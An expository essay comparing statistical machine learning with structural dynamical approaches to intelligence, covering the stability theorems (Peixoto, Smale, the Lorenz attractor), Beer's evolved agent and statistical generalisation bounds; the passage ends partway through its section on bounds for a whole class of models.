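# Statistical machine learning and structural dynamical approaches to intelligence: what each can guarantee and how to compare them

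## The two approaches and the dispute between them

In statistical machine learning, called the statistical approach below, researchers build intelligent systems by fitting a flexible model to data and testing it on data not used for the fitting. Image recognisers, game-playing programs and large language models are all built this way. The structural dynamical approach, a much smaller tradition, treats an intelligent system as a dynamical system, meaning a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. Its researchers try to work out from the rule what the system will do in the long run.

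The dispute between the two approaches is about guarantees, meaning proofs that a specified property holds whenever specified assumptions hold. Critics of the statistical approach say there is no proof that the behaviour of systems fitted to data will persist under small changes to the systems or their surroundings, and that dynamical systems theory could supply one. Defenders answer that engineers have built very capable systems without such proofs, and that testing is the better way to judge them.

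### A classifier fitted to examples

A program that tells pictures of cats from other pictures is a common first example of the statistical approach, and Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, uses it to explain how such learning works. Someone collects images and labels each one "cat" or "non-cat". The network starts with parameters (adjustable numbers) that hold virtually no information about the task. Training scores the network's outputs against the correct labels and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap, over and over. With $n$ labelled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

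$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong that output is. But the designer wants accuracy on new images. The usual reason to expect it is the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every image, in training and in later use, comes from the same source, and no image affects which one comes next.

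A classifier can learn to recognize cats without anyone writing down what a cat is, and the evidence that it works is its score on pictures kept back from training. The labels need not come from people. In a text, each word can serve as the label for the words before it, which is how language models learn from raw writing. Rothschild's central claim is that this gradual, error-driven procedure underlies language models, image generators and game-playing programs, and that they differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback.

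### Watt's governor

The best-known example on the dynamical side comes from eighteenth-century engineering. *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a steady speed. Wheeler's *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (1993) had already set out the comparison, drawing on an earlier manuscript of van Gelder's. The engine drives machinery through a flywheel, and its speed drifts as the workload and boiler pressure change, so something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve.

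A computing governor would do this in steps. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, make the adjustment, and start again. It would need a separate component for each step and an executive to run them in the right order.

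Watt's governor has no such components. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder described the arms with one equation:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta \;-\; \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta \;-\; r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

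In this equation $\theta$ is the angle of the arms (no longer a set of network parameters), $\omega$ the speed of the engine, $n$ a gearing constant, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. The engine's rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back, and friction damps their motion. The engine has its own equation, in which its speed depends on the valve and therefore on $\theta$. Each device continually alters the rule by which the other moves, a relation van Gelder calls coupling.

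Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor controls the engine's speed without representing it, and that human thinking might work in a similar way. The obvious objection is that the arm angle rises and falls with the speed and so represents it. According to Wheeler, van Gelder replied that this correlation holds only at equilibrium, whereas the governor does its important work away from equilibrium, and that the angle is a cause of the speed as well as an effect of it. According to the psychologist Tonneau, William Bechtel nonetheless argued in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, held that a full account of cognition would need both computational and dynamical notions.

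Van Gelder was trying to explain minds and was not writing about safety, but the governor is relevant to guarantees because anyone who has its equations can work out mathematically whether its speed will settle before building it. James Clerk Maxwell did this kind of analysis in the 1860s. The cat classifier also has an exact formula, and its designer can read every parameter, but nobody can write down the process that will supply its future pictures.

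### From Ashby to the present

The dynamical approach predates van Gelder. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, argued in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that adaptive behaviour is a search for stability. He built a machine, the homeostat, that changed its settings at random whenever certain quantities left their permitted range, and stopped once it found settings that kept them within that range. The French mathematician René Thom, in *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972), studied forms that persist when the equations behind them change slightly, and classified the sudden jumps that smooth changes in a few parameters can produce. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied Thom's ideas to behaviour, such as a dog's sudden switches between attack and flight as its rage and fear vary. By the 1990s cognitive scientists had adopted the mathematics. Schöner (2008) presents it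 as the framework for formalising embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings.

Current advocates of the structural dynamical approach do not form a single school. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) draws on control theory and machine learning. It puts stability before optimality, reversing the priorities of ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). *General Machine Learning* (2026) presents a theory of learning for systems whose operating conditions change. It requires these systems to maintain structural closure, dynamical stability, bounded statistical capacity and "evaluative invariance across regime shifts". *Teleodynamic Learning a new Paradigm For Interpretable AI* (2026) describes learning as movement through a constrained dynamical system, guided by the sum of penalties for prediction error, structural complexity and resource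 use. These programmes share some vocabulary, but each has its own definitions, so a theorem proved in one does not automatically carry over to another.

The wider study of intelligence is just as divided. *Mathematics of Intelligences*, a white paper by Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues from a 2024 research programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, finds that the communities working on intelligence remain largely disconnected, in large part because they lack a shared mathematical language. It treats dynamical systems as one useful framework for living systems, alongside Bayesian modelling and reinforcement learning.

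### Four things called stability

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from the word "stability", which has several meanings. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) lists several kinds of stability from dynamical systems and control alone, and machine learning adds more. Four kinds matter here, and each requires that a small change in one thing leave another nearly the same.

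| Name | What changes a little | What it means for the thing to be stable |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | The state of the system | A system that starts near an equilibrium stays near it, while its equations remain fixed. |
| Structural stability | The equations | The qualitative pattern of all trajectories survives any sufficiently small change to the equations. |
| Algorithmic stability | The training data | Replacing one training example changes the learned model's loss only slightly. |
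| Stability of a training run | The training process | A small disturbance to training does not throw it off course. |

Watt's governor shows that a system can have a Lyapunov stable balance point without being structurally stable. If the engine speed is constant and the hinges have no friction ($r = 0$), a small push to the balanced arms sets them swinging around the balance point forever. They stay close to it, so the balance point is Lyapunov stable. But with even the slightest friction, the swinging dies away and the arms come to rest. The frictionless governor is therefore not structurally stable, because an arbitrarily small change to the equation turns endless oscillation into settling. If the hinges had some friction to begin with, a little more or less would affect only how the arms settle.

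Algorithmic stability measures how much the cat classifier's loss changes when one training picture is replaced with another and the classifier is retrained. It does not measure how either the original or the retrained classifier responds when someone alters the picture being classified.

The stability of a training run is a separate property, since a network can train smoothly and still change its answer when a few pixels change. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) studies training stability with StabilityBench, a tool that perturbs training in controlled ways and measures the effect. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, is itself a dynamical system, so even a thoroughly statistical model has a dynamical side. The claim that "dynamical systems are stable and neural networks are not" is ambiguous unless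 its author specifies which kind of stability is meant.

### The critics' argument

Different critics supply different parts of the case against the statistical approach. Assembled into one argument, it runs as follows.

1. A trustworthy intelligent system must keep its qualitative behaviour under small changes.
2. Mathematicians can prove that structural dynamical systems do so.
3. They cannot prove it of statistically trained systems.
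4. So the statistical approach is the wrong foundation for intelligent systems.

To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, a critic also has to assume that trusting a system requires proof that it will keep its behaviour under small changes. The list omits this assumption, which is needed because a system might keep its behaviour even if nobody has proved that it will.

Premise 1 has the widest support. *Stabilization Learning* and *General Machine Learning* both build a version of it into their frameworks. Support for premise 2 comes mainly from control theory, the engineering discipline that designs devices like the governor. *Stabilization Learning* describes one branch of it, certificate learning, in which engineers design a controller together with a Lyapunov function and use the function to prove that the controlled system is stable. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises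 as the system runs, like the energy of a damped pendulum. Theorems on structural stability also support premise 2 for certain classes of equations. *Teleodynamic Learning a new Paradigm For Interpretable AI* also has a convergence theorem, but it covers how the parameters change during learning, not how a finished system behaves in use.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, write from a control engineering perspective with automated driving in mind. They argue that the performance of classical statistical methods falls rapidly once the i.i.d. assumption fails, and that even minor changes in the data distribution can have a large effect. Cars routinely encounter such changes through sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration.

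How serious this is depends partly on whether the model predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. If it predicts an effect from its cause, such as acceleration from force in Newton's second law, the learned relation can still hold when the inputs change. In object recognition, the object causes the picture, and the model infers the object from the picture. A change in how often each kind of object appears can therefore alter the relation the model learned.

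Ullrich and colleagues also point out that the two fields mean different things by stability. Control engineers treat it as a property of systems that change over time. AI researchers apply the term to both static and dynamic systems, and have so far used it mainly to describe whether a model still performs well when the dataset shifts. To address this difference, Ullrich and colleagues propose three definitions for AI systems in general, all of which concern $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each output $Y$ given the input $X$.

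- **Robustness.** The designer lists the circumstances that should make no difference, such as sensor noise, and gives each a permitted range. The system is robust if $P(Y|X)$ is the same under any two combinations of circumstances within those ranges.
- **Sensitivity.** The designer lists the circumstances that should make a difference. When one of them changes by an amount $\delta$ larger than a threshold $\tau$, $P(Y|X)$ has to shift by an amount between $(\alpha-\epsilon)\,\delta/\tau$ and $(\alpha+\epsilon)\,\delta/\tau$, where $\alpha$ is the desired response and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution departs from another.
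- **Stability.** This applies only to systems with an internal memory. Let $D[t]$ be the divergence between $P(Y|X)$ at time $t$ and at the step before. Except at the moments when a disturbance strikes, $D[t+1] - D[t] \le 0$ must hold, so the changes from step to step never grow.

The stability condition has the same form as Lyapunov's but is weaker, because changes that never grow need not die out. For example, if a system's output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centre of the curve moves by one unit at every step, then $D[t]$ equals one half at each step and the condition holds, yet the output drifts away without limit. The definition of stability also excludes attention-based transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because Ullrich and colleagues class them as systems without an internal memory.

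Their notion of sensitivity complicates premise 1. If a child on the pavement starts to behave slightly differently, a self-driving car may need to change its decision to stay safe. A trustworthy system therefore has to ignore some small changes and respond to others, and somebody has to specify in advance which ones it should ignore.

Ullrich and colleagues are cautious about premise 3. Researchers have applied control methods to neural networks, including Lyapunov stability and Lipschitz bounds (limits on how much an output can change for a given change in input), but mostly for selected architectures. Ullrich and colleagues find that a general method is missing. They define what such a method would have to establish, but do not establish it for any particular system.

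They doubt that classical methods tied to the i.i.d. assumption will lead to the autonomy that engineers want, but they do not conclude that the statistical approach is the wrong foundation. They place their hopes in other systems that also learn from data, such as those that have memory, adapt to context or generalise better. They add that models built on explicit causal structure have trouble with images, where statistical methods can help.

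Bui (2025), in the single-author preprint *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, accepts the conclusion, calling neural networks "static function approximators" and holding that artificial general intelligence cannot emerge from them at any scale. Bui's case is conceptual. It draws on philosophical arguments about understanding, such as John Searle's Chinese Room (a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without knowing any Chinese), and on the complaint that present architectures cannot restructure themselves. Missing proofs of stability play little part in it. Bui therefore does not rely on the premises, many of which Ullrich and colleagues accept without drawing the conclusion.

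### The defenders' answer

The opposing thesis has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, guarantees are useful but capability does not depend on them. Rothschild gives historical grounds for this view. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised neural networks for treating learning as "a sort of statistical modeling". They thought that a learner sensitive to frequencies would never acquire the systematic rules that human thought requires. Rothschild replies that the accomplishments of language models and other systems suggest that statistical modelling is very powerful. He discusses what these systems can learn and makes no claim about what anyone can prove about them.

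Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, agree that modern AI works and that nobody has a theory of why. They compare its current state to the period between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful electrical devices but could not yet explain them. They think that continuing to build without a theory is probably unsustainable. The foundations they propose lie inside the statistical approach. One is sparse compositionality, the idea that the functions worth learning are built from a small number of reusable parts. The other, which they call genericity, is partly a stability condition, which requires that the functions to be learned change little under small perturbations so that simple training methods can find them. Genericity is therefore an assumption about the world the model has to learn, and does not by itself limit how the trained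 model behaves. Some of their claims are already theorems, while others are working assumptions.

The strong form of the thesis is that asking for guarantees misdirects research. On this view, researchers would put effort into systems simple enough to prove things about, at the expense of systems that can do the work people want, when they could learn more by testing the capable systems. Rothschild does not go this far, and Poggio and Gabrieli lean toward the opposite view.

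A critic can fully accept the weak form and still refuse to trust a system without a proof. The two sides then disagree only if "foundation" in the critics' conclusion means a foundation for capability. The strong form rules out that compromise because it contradicts the critics' unstated assumption that trust requires a proof.

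## What can be proved about a system whose equations are known

According to premise 2 of the critics' argument, mathematicians can prove that structural dynamical systems keep their qualitative behaviour under small changes. They have studied this property, called structural stability, since the 1930s. Their results are strong for systems with one or two variables and much weaker for larger ones.

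### The formal definition

A vector field assigns to every state the direction and speed at which the state changes, so it is another way of writing a system's equations. The definition that follows is the one in Pugh and Peixoto (2008), *Structural stability*. A vector field $X$ on a bounded state space $M$ is structurally stable if there is some $\delta > 0$ with the following property. Take any other vector field $Y$ that satisfies, at every state $x$,

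$$\|X(x)-Y(x)\| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|DX(x)-DY(x)\| < \delta .$$

Then $X$ and $Y$ are topologically equivalent, which means that there is a homeomorphism $h: M \to M$ that carries the trajectories of $X$ onto those of $Y$ and preserves their direction of travel. A homeomorphism stretches and bends a space without tearing it or gluing parts together.

$DX$ is the matrix of first derivatives, which measures how sharply $X$ varies with the state. A change is C¹-small when it alters both the vector field and its derivatives only a little. The condition on derivatives matters because a tiny but very steep change can disrupt any equilibrium. Suppose a system settles at $x = 1$, where its rate of change passes through zero with slope −2. Adding $0.001\sin(100{,}000\,x)$ alters the rate by at most 0.001, but the slope of the added term reaches 100, and dozens of new equilibria appear around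 $x = 1$.

The frictionless governor has already supplied one system that fails the test. An ordinary oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, makes it easier to see why:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -x - r\,v$$

Here $x$ is the position, $v$ the velocity and $r$ the damping. When $r = 0$, every trajectory is a closed loop around the rest point, but when $r$ is positive, every trajectory converges to that point. A homeomorphism maps closed loops to closed loops, so no homeomorphism can map one set of trajectories onto the other. At $r = 0.01$ the swings take about 22 cycles to shrink by half, so someone who watched only one or two could easily miss the damping.

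*Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems* (Araújo and Viana, 2008) calls a linear system hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its matrix lies on the imaginary axis. Eigenvalues with negative real part correspond to decay, those with positive real part to growth, and those on the axis to neither. The damped oscillator is hyperbolic. When $r$ is small, both of its eigenvalues have real part $-r/2$. Eigenvalues move continuously as the coefficients change, so a small enough change leaves them on the same side of the axis.

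Two hyperbolic linear systems with the same number of variables are topologically equivalent exactly when they have the same number of eigenvalues with negative real part. An oscillator with $r = 0.01$, which swings hundreds of times before it comes to rest, is therefore equivalent to one with $r = 3$, which returns slowly without swinging. Topological equivalence does not preserve distances, speeds or times, all of which usually matter to an engineer.

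### A worked example

A system with one variable and two attractors is simple enough to work out completely:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + \mu, \qquad -2 \le x \le 2$$

The constant $\mu$ is a steady push on the system. With $\mu = 0$, the rate of change is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The slope of this rate, $1 - 3x^2$, is −2 at −1 and 1, so nearby states move towards those points. It is 1 at 0, so nearby states move away. Trajectories that start below 0 approach −1, and those that start above 0 approach 1. At the ends of the interval, trajectories move inwards.

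Rahman and Blackmore (2023) prove structural stability results for systems of this size in *The One-dimensional Version of Peixoto's Structural Stability Theorem*, using little more than calculus. The essential condition is that the graph of the rate has a nonzero slope at every equilibrium. The graph then crosses zero at each equilibrium, and a small change to the equation moves the crossing without removing it. All three crossings here have nonzero slopes, so the two-attractor pattern is structurally stable.

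How large a push the left attractor can withstand is a separate calculation. Between −2 and 0, the curve $x - x^3$ is lowest at $x = -1/\sqrt{3}$, where it equals $-2/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about −0.385. Raising $\mu$ lifts the whole curve, and when $\mu$ reaches about 0.385, this low point touches zero and the left attractor merges with the boundary and disappears.

| Push $\mu$ | Left attractor | Boundary | Right attractor |
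|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.385 | merges with the boundary at −0.58 | merges with the left attractor | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 |

A push in the other direction destroys the right attractor at −0.385. Between these limits the system is topologically equivalent to the original, but the size of knock it can withstand changes. With no push, it takes a knock of more than 1 to move a system resting at the left attractor into the other basin of attraction. At $\mu = 0.3$, a knock of 0.45 is enough.

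The figure 0.385 also applies only to a constant push. A perturbation $p(x)$ that varies with $x$ can flatten the curve as well as shift it, so a slightly smaller one can break the pattern. The pattern can break only if the new rate and its slope are both zero at the same state, which requires $|p(x)| = |x - x^3|$ and $|p'(x)| = |1 - 3x^2|$ there. On this interval, the larger of the two right-hand sides never falls below about 0.363. Any perturbation whose size and slope both stay under 0.363 therefore leaves the pattern intact, so 0.363 is a valid $\delta$ for the definition.

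The theorem establishes only that some positive $\delta$ exists, not how large it is. The equation $dx/dt = 0.01x - x^3$ satisfies the same condition and has the same pattern, with attractors at −0.1 and 0.1, but a constant push of 0.000385 destroys that pattern. Both systems are structurally stable, but this one's margin is a thousand times smaller.

### Two variables

Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced the idea in 1937 under the name of "rough" systems. They considered systems of two equations on a disc, with every trajectory at the edge heading inwards, and announced that such a system is structurally stable if and only if it meets two conditions:

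- **Every equilibrium and every closed orbit is hyperbolic.** Near an equilibrium this is the eigenvalue condition above. Near a closed orbit it means that a small deviation either grows or shrinks by a definite factor with each circuit.
- **No trajectory connects saddle points.** A saddle attracts along one direction and repels along another. A trajectory that leaves one saddle and arrives exactly at another (or back at the first) depends on a coincidence, and an arbitrarily small change makes it miss.

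With the theorem, it is enough to inspect a system alone instead of comparing it with infinitely many nearby systems. The theorem was stated before it was fully proved. Pugh and Peixoto report that the first published proof, from 1952, contained mistakes, and that Marília and Maurício Peixoto supplied another in 1959.

In 1962 Maurício Peixoto extended the characterisation to flows (systems that run in continuous time) on any compact orientable surface, such as a sphere or the surface of a ring. He also proved that the structurally stable flows are open and dense among all flows on such a surface. "Open" means that every flow sufficiently close to a stable one is also stable, and "dense" means that a modeller can make any flow stable with an arbitrarily small change. With two variables, systems like the frictionless oscillator are therefore exceptions. However, density does not imply high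 probability, because an open and dense set can still occupy a small part of a space.

Whether a system is structurally stable also depends on which changes are allowed. Pugh and Peixoto give the example of a sphere rotating about its axis, where every trajectory except the poles is a circle of latitude. This flow is structurally stable if only area-preserving changes are allowed, but not if any C¹-small change is allowed. A designer who can rule out some kinds of change on physical grounds may therefore be able to prove more.

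### Three variables and more

Peixoto's results do not carry over to higher dimensions, although the American mathematician Stephen Smale at first expected them to. His horseshoe map is one of the reasons. The map stretches a square, folds it into a horseshoe and lays it back over itself. Some points never leave the square, and each can be described by a sequence of 0s and 1s that records which of two strips it lands in at each step. Every possible sequence corresponds to exactly one such point, so the map has infinitely many periodic orbits. Araújo and Viana explain that this whole structure persists under every sufficiently small C¹ change to the map.

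A structurally stable system can therefore be chaotic. Another of their examples takes a point in a unit square, replaces its coordinates $(x, y)$ with $(2x + y,\; x + y)$, and keeps only the fractional parts. This map is structurally stable, but each step multiplies a typical small difference between two points by about 2.6, so after about fourteen steps a difference of one millionth is comparable to the width of the square. A proof of structural stability concerns the pattern that all trajectories form together and does not make any one of them predictable.

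In 1966 Smale proved that structurally stable systems are not dense in higher dimensions, so some systems cannot be made structurally stable by any sufficiently small change. Mathematicians then tried weaker definitions, such as Ω-stability, which requires only the recurrent part of the dynamics to keep its pattern under small changes. In 1970 Ralph Abraham and Smale showed that Ω-stable systems are not dense either.

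Mathematicians eventually found an exact characterisation of structurally stable systems, using a condition that Smale named Axiom A and another called strong transversality. Axiom A requires that, at all the states to which trajectories keep returning, some directions contract and others expand at uniform rates, apart from the direction of travel. It also requires that periodic orbits come arbitrarily close to every such state. Strong transversality generalises Andronov and Pontryagin's ban on saddle connections. Joel Robbin (1971) and Clark Robinson (1976) proved that systems meeting both conditions are structurally stable. Ricardo Mañé proved the converse in 1988 for systems that move in discrete steps, and Hu and Hayashi completed the result for continuous time in the 1990s.

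The characterisation holds in every dimension, but applying it to a given system requires locating all the recurrent states and establishing uniform rates of expansion and contraction across them. A graph is enough for this in one dimension, but there is usually no comparable picture for systems with many variables. For some classes of equations, no algorithm can decide in general whether trajectories settle down.

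### The Lorenz attractor

A well-known system of three equations shows how much work a single case can take. Edward Lorenz studied it in 1963 as a crude model of the atmosphere:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 28x - y - xz, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

In simulations, almost every trajectory approaches a butterfly-shaped set and then circles its two wings in an irregular order. Nearby trajectories separate quickly, but the set looks the same from run to run and after small changes to the equations' parameters.

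The attractor is not structurally stable, because it contains an equilibrium, the origin. At a typical point of the attractor, one direction contracts, one expands, and the direction of travel does neither. The origin has no direction of travel, and two directions contract there while one expands. Hyperbolicity requires these directions to vary continuously across the attractor, which they cannot do at the origin, so the attractor is not hyperbolic and Axiom A fails.

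*Structural stability of Lorenz attractors* (Guckenheimer and Williams, 1979) shows how structural stability fails in a geometric model, a flow constructed to behave as Lorenz's equations appear to. Two trajectories leave the origin, one on each side, and each loops around the two wings forever. Writing 0 for each loop around one wing and 1 for each loop around the other gives an infinite sequence for each trajectory. Two model flows have topologically equivalent attractors only if their pairs of sequences agree, up to a mirror image. A tiny change to the flow can alter a digit far along one of the sequences, and the new attractor is then not equivalent to the old one. Uncountably many topologically different attractors arise in this way.

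But only the two sequences can change. Guckenheimer and Williams proved that every flow close to the model has an attractor of the same general kind, and that a family with two parameters contains all the types that occur nearby. If the changes preserve the symmetry between the wings, one parameter is enough.

They left open whether the model matched Lorenz's actual equations. Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that it does in the respects that matter here. Part of the proof is a computer program:

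1. Tucker covered a region of the plane $z = 27$ with small rectangles and had the program follow each one along the flow until it returned to the plane. The program used interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range certain to contain it, so rounding errors could not spoil the result.
2. The program checked that every rectangle returned inside the region, so that trajectories starting there stay trapped.
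3. It attached a cone of directions to each rectangle and checked that the flow carried cones into cones and, in the long run, stretched the directions inside them.
4. Near the origin trajectories become arbitrarily slow and a computer cannot follow them all. There Tucker changed coordinates so that the equations became almost linear, and derived the estimates by hand.

Tucker proved that Lorenz's equations have a chaotic attractor, which persists under small changes to their coefficients. The theorem also establishes that the long-run average of any given continuous quantity is the same for almost every starting point in the basin of attraction. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, later certified Tucker's computations with an algorithm whose correctness had been checked in the proof software Isabelle/HOL.

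*Robust transitivity of singular hyperbolic attractors* (2020) proves that, for an open and dense set of C¹ vector fields, attractors of this kind stay in one piece under small changes to the field. A full classification is still far off, even in three dimensions, according to *Upper, down, two-sided Lorenz attractor, collisions, merging and switching* (2021).

The Lorenz system makes premise 1 look less precise, because the "qualitative behaviour" that must survive small changes to the equations could mean the exact topological pattern or only the existence of a chaotic attractor. Lorenz's system fails the first requirement but provably meets the second, so the critics need to specify which they mean.

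### A small agent that tells objects apart

None of these systems does anything intelligent. The most thorough attempt to bring the same mathematics to a cognitive task is more than twenty years old. In 2003 Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, examined a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. It moves only left and right, and seven rays measure the distance to the object above it. Its network has 14 neurons: seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a state $s_i$ that obeys

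$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j + \theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

where $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with adjustable gain $g_j$ and bias $\theta_j$, and $I_i$ is the input from the rays.

Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connection strengths. It varied them and kept the agents that ended closest to the circles and furthest from the diamonds in 24 trial drops. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on those drops and 97.08% on 10,000 drops from random positions. Although the agent is a dynamical system, Beer fitted its parameters to examples and tested it on cases outside the fitting set, much as a statistical modeller would.

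Beer analysed the agent's dynamics afterwards. The agent first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. Beer found that the agent relies mainly on the object's width and does not decide at any single moment. When he swapped a circle for a diamond partway through a fall, the outcome depended on exactly when he made the swap, until very late in the fall.

Beer then explained this behaviour at three levels. At the first level, he treated the agent and the falling object as one system with 16 variables, and plotted three of them. The trajectories form two bundles that wind around each other. If the bundles collide at the midline, the agent catches the object. As objects get wider, the bundles unwind and miss. This explained why the agent tended, oddly, to catch some shapes that were nearly diamonds. Beer also used it to predict two further ranges of mistaken catches,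 for diamonds wider than any used in the evolution. He tested such diamonds and found both ranges.

At the second level, he separated the agent from its surroundings by holding the object still at each possible position and calculating the velocity at which the agent would eventually settle. When the object moves, this velocity keeps changing, and the neurons lag behind. The lag carries the agent past the midline, which produces the scanning. At the third level, he traced the effects to individual neurons. He correctly predicted that the agent would avoid a circle if the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 was briefly cut at the moment when the agent would normally stop over the circle.

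These explanations and confirmed predictions are impressive, but Beer did not prove that the agent's behaviour survives small changes. The theorems above do not apply directly, because the object is always falling and so the combined system has no equilibria or closed orbits. The vector field is also not smooth, because the input from a ray jumps when the object's edge crosses it. One failure does follow strictly from the equations. The agent's body and network are symmetrical, so if a diamond starts exactly above the agent's centre, nothing can push the agent to either side, and it catches the diamond.

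Beer wrote that it was still impossible to characterise the full 16-dimensional dynamics, and argued that this was usually unnecessary because the agent visits only a tiny part of its state space. That argument is reasonable if the goal is to explain typical behaviour, but weaker if the goal is a guarantee, since the rare states are often the ones that matter.

In his commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark praised Beer's analysis highly and took it as a concrete sample of the understanding that dynamicists can realistically hope for. Beer had not yet established whether his findings held for other agents evolved on the same task, although he and his colleagues had made such a comparison for circuits that control walking. He planned to move on to tasks that need short-term memory and selective attention. In *Active categorical perception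 of object shapes in a simulated anthropomorphic robotic arm*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi applied the approach to a larger body, a simulated arm under neural control that distinguishes shapes by touch. These tasks are still very small compared with those of current AI systems.

### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is true of some structural dynamical systems but not of the class as a whole. It holds for most systems with one or two variables, in Peixoto's sense of "most", and for Axiom A systems with strong transversality in any number of dimensions. A weaker version holds for Lorenz's three equations, but proving it took decades of work and computer assistance. Most high-dimensional systems that people build or simulate have no proof of the premise, and Smale's result shows that a small adjustment to the system will not always make one possible.

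Even when a proof exists, it applies only to the equations as written. The definition covers only small changes to a fixed rule on a fixed set of variables. A real governor has worn hinges, delays in its linkage and a boiler whose pressure varies with time. Some of these amount to small changes in the equation for the arms. But a delay or a new variable changes the state space, so covering it requires a further theorem or a larger model. Engineers who need a definite safe region for a particular device therefore tend to look for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function.

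The theorems also don't depend on where the equations came from. Once training has stopped, a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its own state back into itself) is a dynamical system with known equations, just as Beer's agent was. If those equations are smooth, the theorems apply to it just as they do to a system designed by hand. The main obstacle is the number of variables, which would also be a problem for a hand-designed system of the same size.

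## What can be proved about a model fitted to data

The size of a large network makes its equations hard to analyse, but statisticians can prove things about a trained model without analysing them, by treating it as a black box and counting its mistakes. Premise 3 of the critics' argument is that nobody can prove that statistically trained systems keep their behaviour under small changes. It is easy to confuse this with the broader claim that such systems have no guarantees at all. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, writes that complex machine-learning models "do not provide guarantees on their performance", but uses "guarantees" to mean enough reliability to run a system in real conditions without regular human supervision. Proved guarantees do exist for these models, and some are decades old.

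### A test on fresh examples

Some tasks are defined precisely enough that a program can be proved to do them correctly. In *Intelligence artificielle*, Bottou gives the example of deciding whether a drawn shape is connected. Connectedness has an exact mathematical definition, and a simple program provably detects it. There is no such definition for whether the shape represents a mouse, so a program that decides this can't be proved correct. The alternative is to record how the program performs and draw statistical conclusions.

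Suppose the designer of the cat classifier keeps back $n$ labelled pictures and runs the finished classifier on them. Its true error is the probability that it gets the next picture from the same source wrong. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the measured error lies, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true error. For 10,000 pictures and $\delta = 0.05$ this margin is about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier gets 3% of the test pictures wrong, the designer can be 95% confident that its true error is below 4.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

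The formula does not include any property of the classifier, so the margin is the same for a network with billions of parameters as for a rule with one. The margin is valid only if the i.i.d. assumption holds and the designer did not use the test pictures to choose the classifier.

The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the designer tries 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 pictures and keeps the best, the margin has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 to ensure this widens the margin to 2.3 points. The problem is worse for language models because, as Bottou points out, nobody can ensure that their training data and the test data are separate.

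### Bounds for a whole class of models

Training is also a search through candidate models, only a vastly bigger one. To trust the error measured on the training data itself, a statistician needs a margin that holds for every model the search could have produced. If there are $K$ of them, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, there are $2^{16 \times 124{,}000{,}000}$ possible models, and it would take about 690 million independent examples to bring the margin below 100 percentage points. Words in the same text are not independent, so the natural choice is to count each document as one example. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters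 than training documents.

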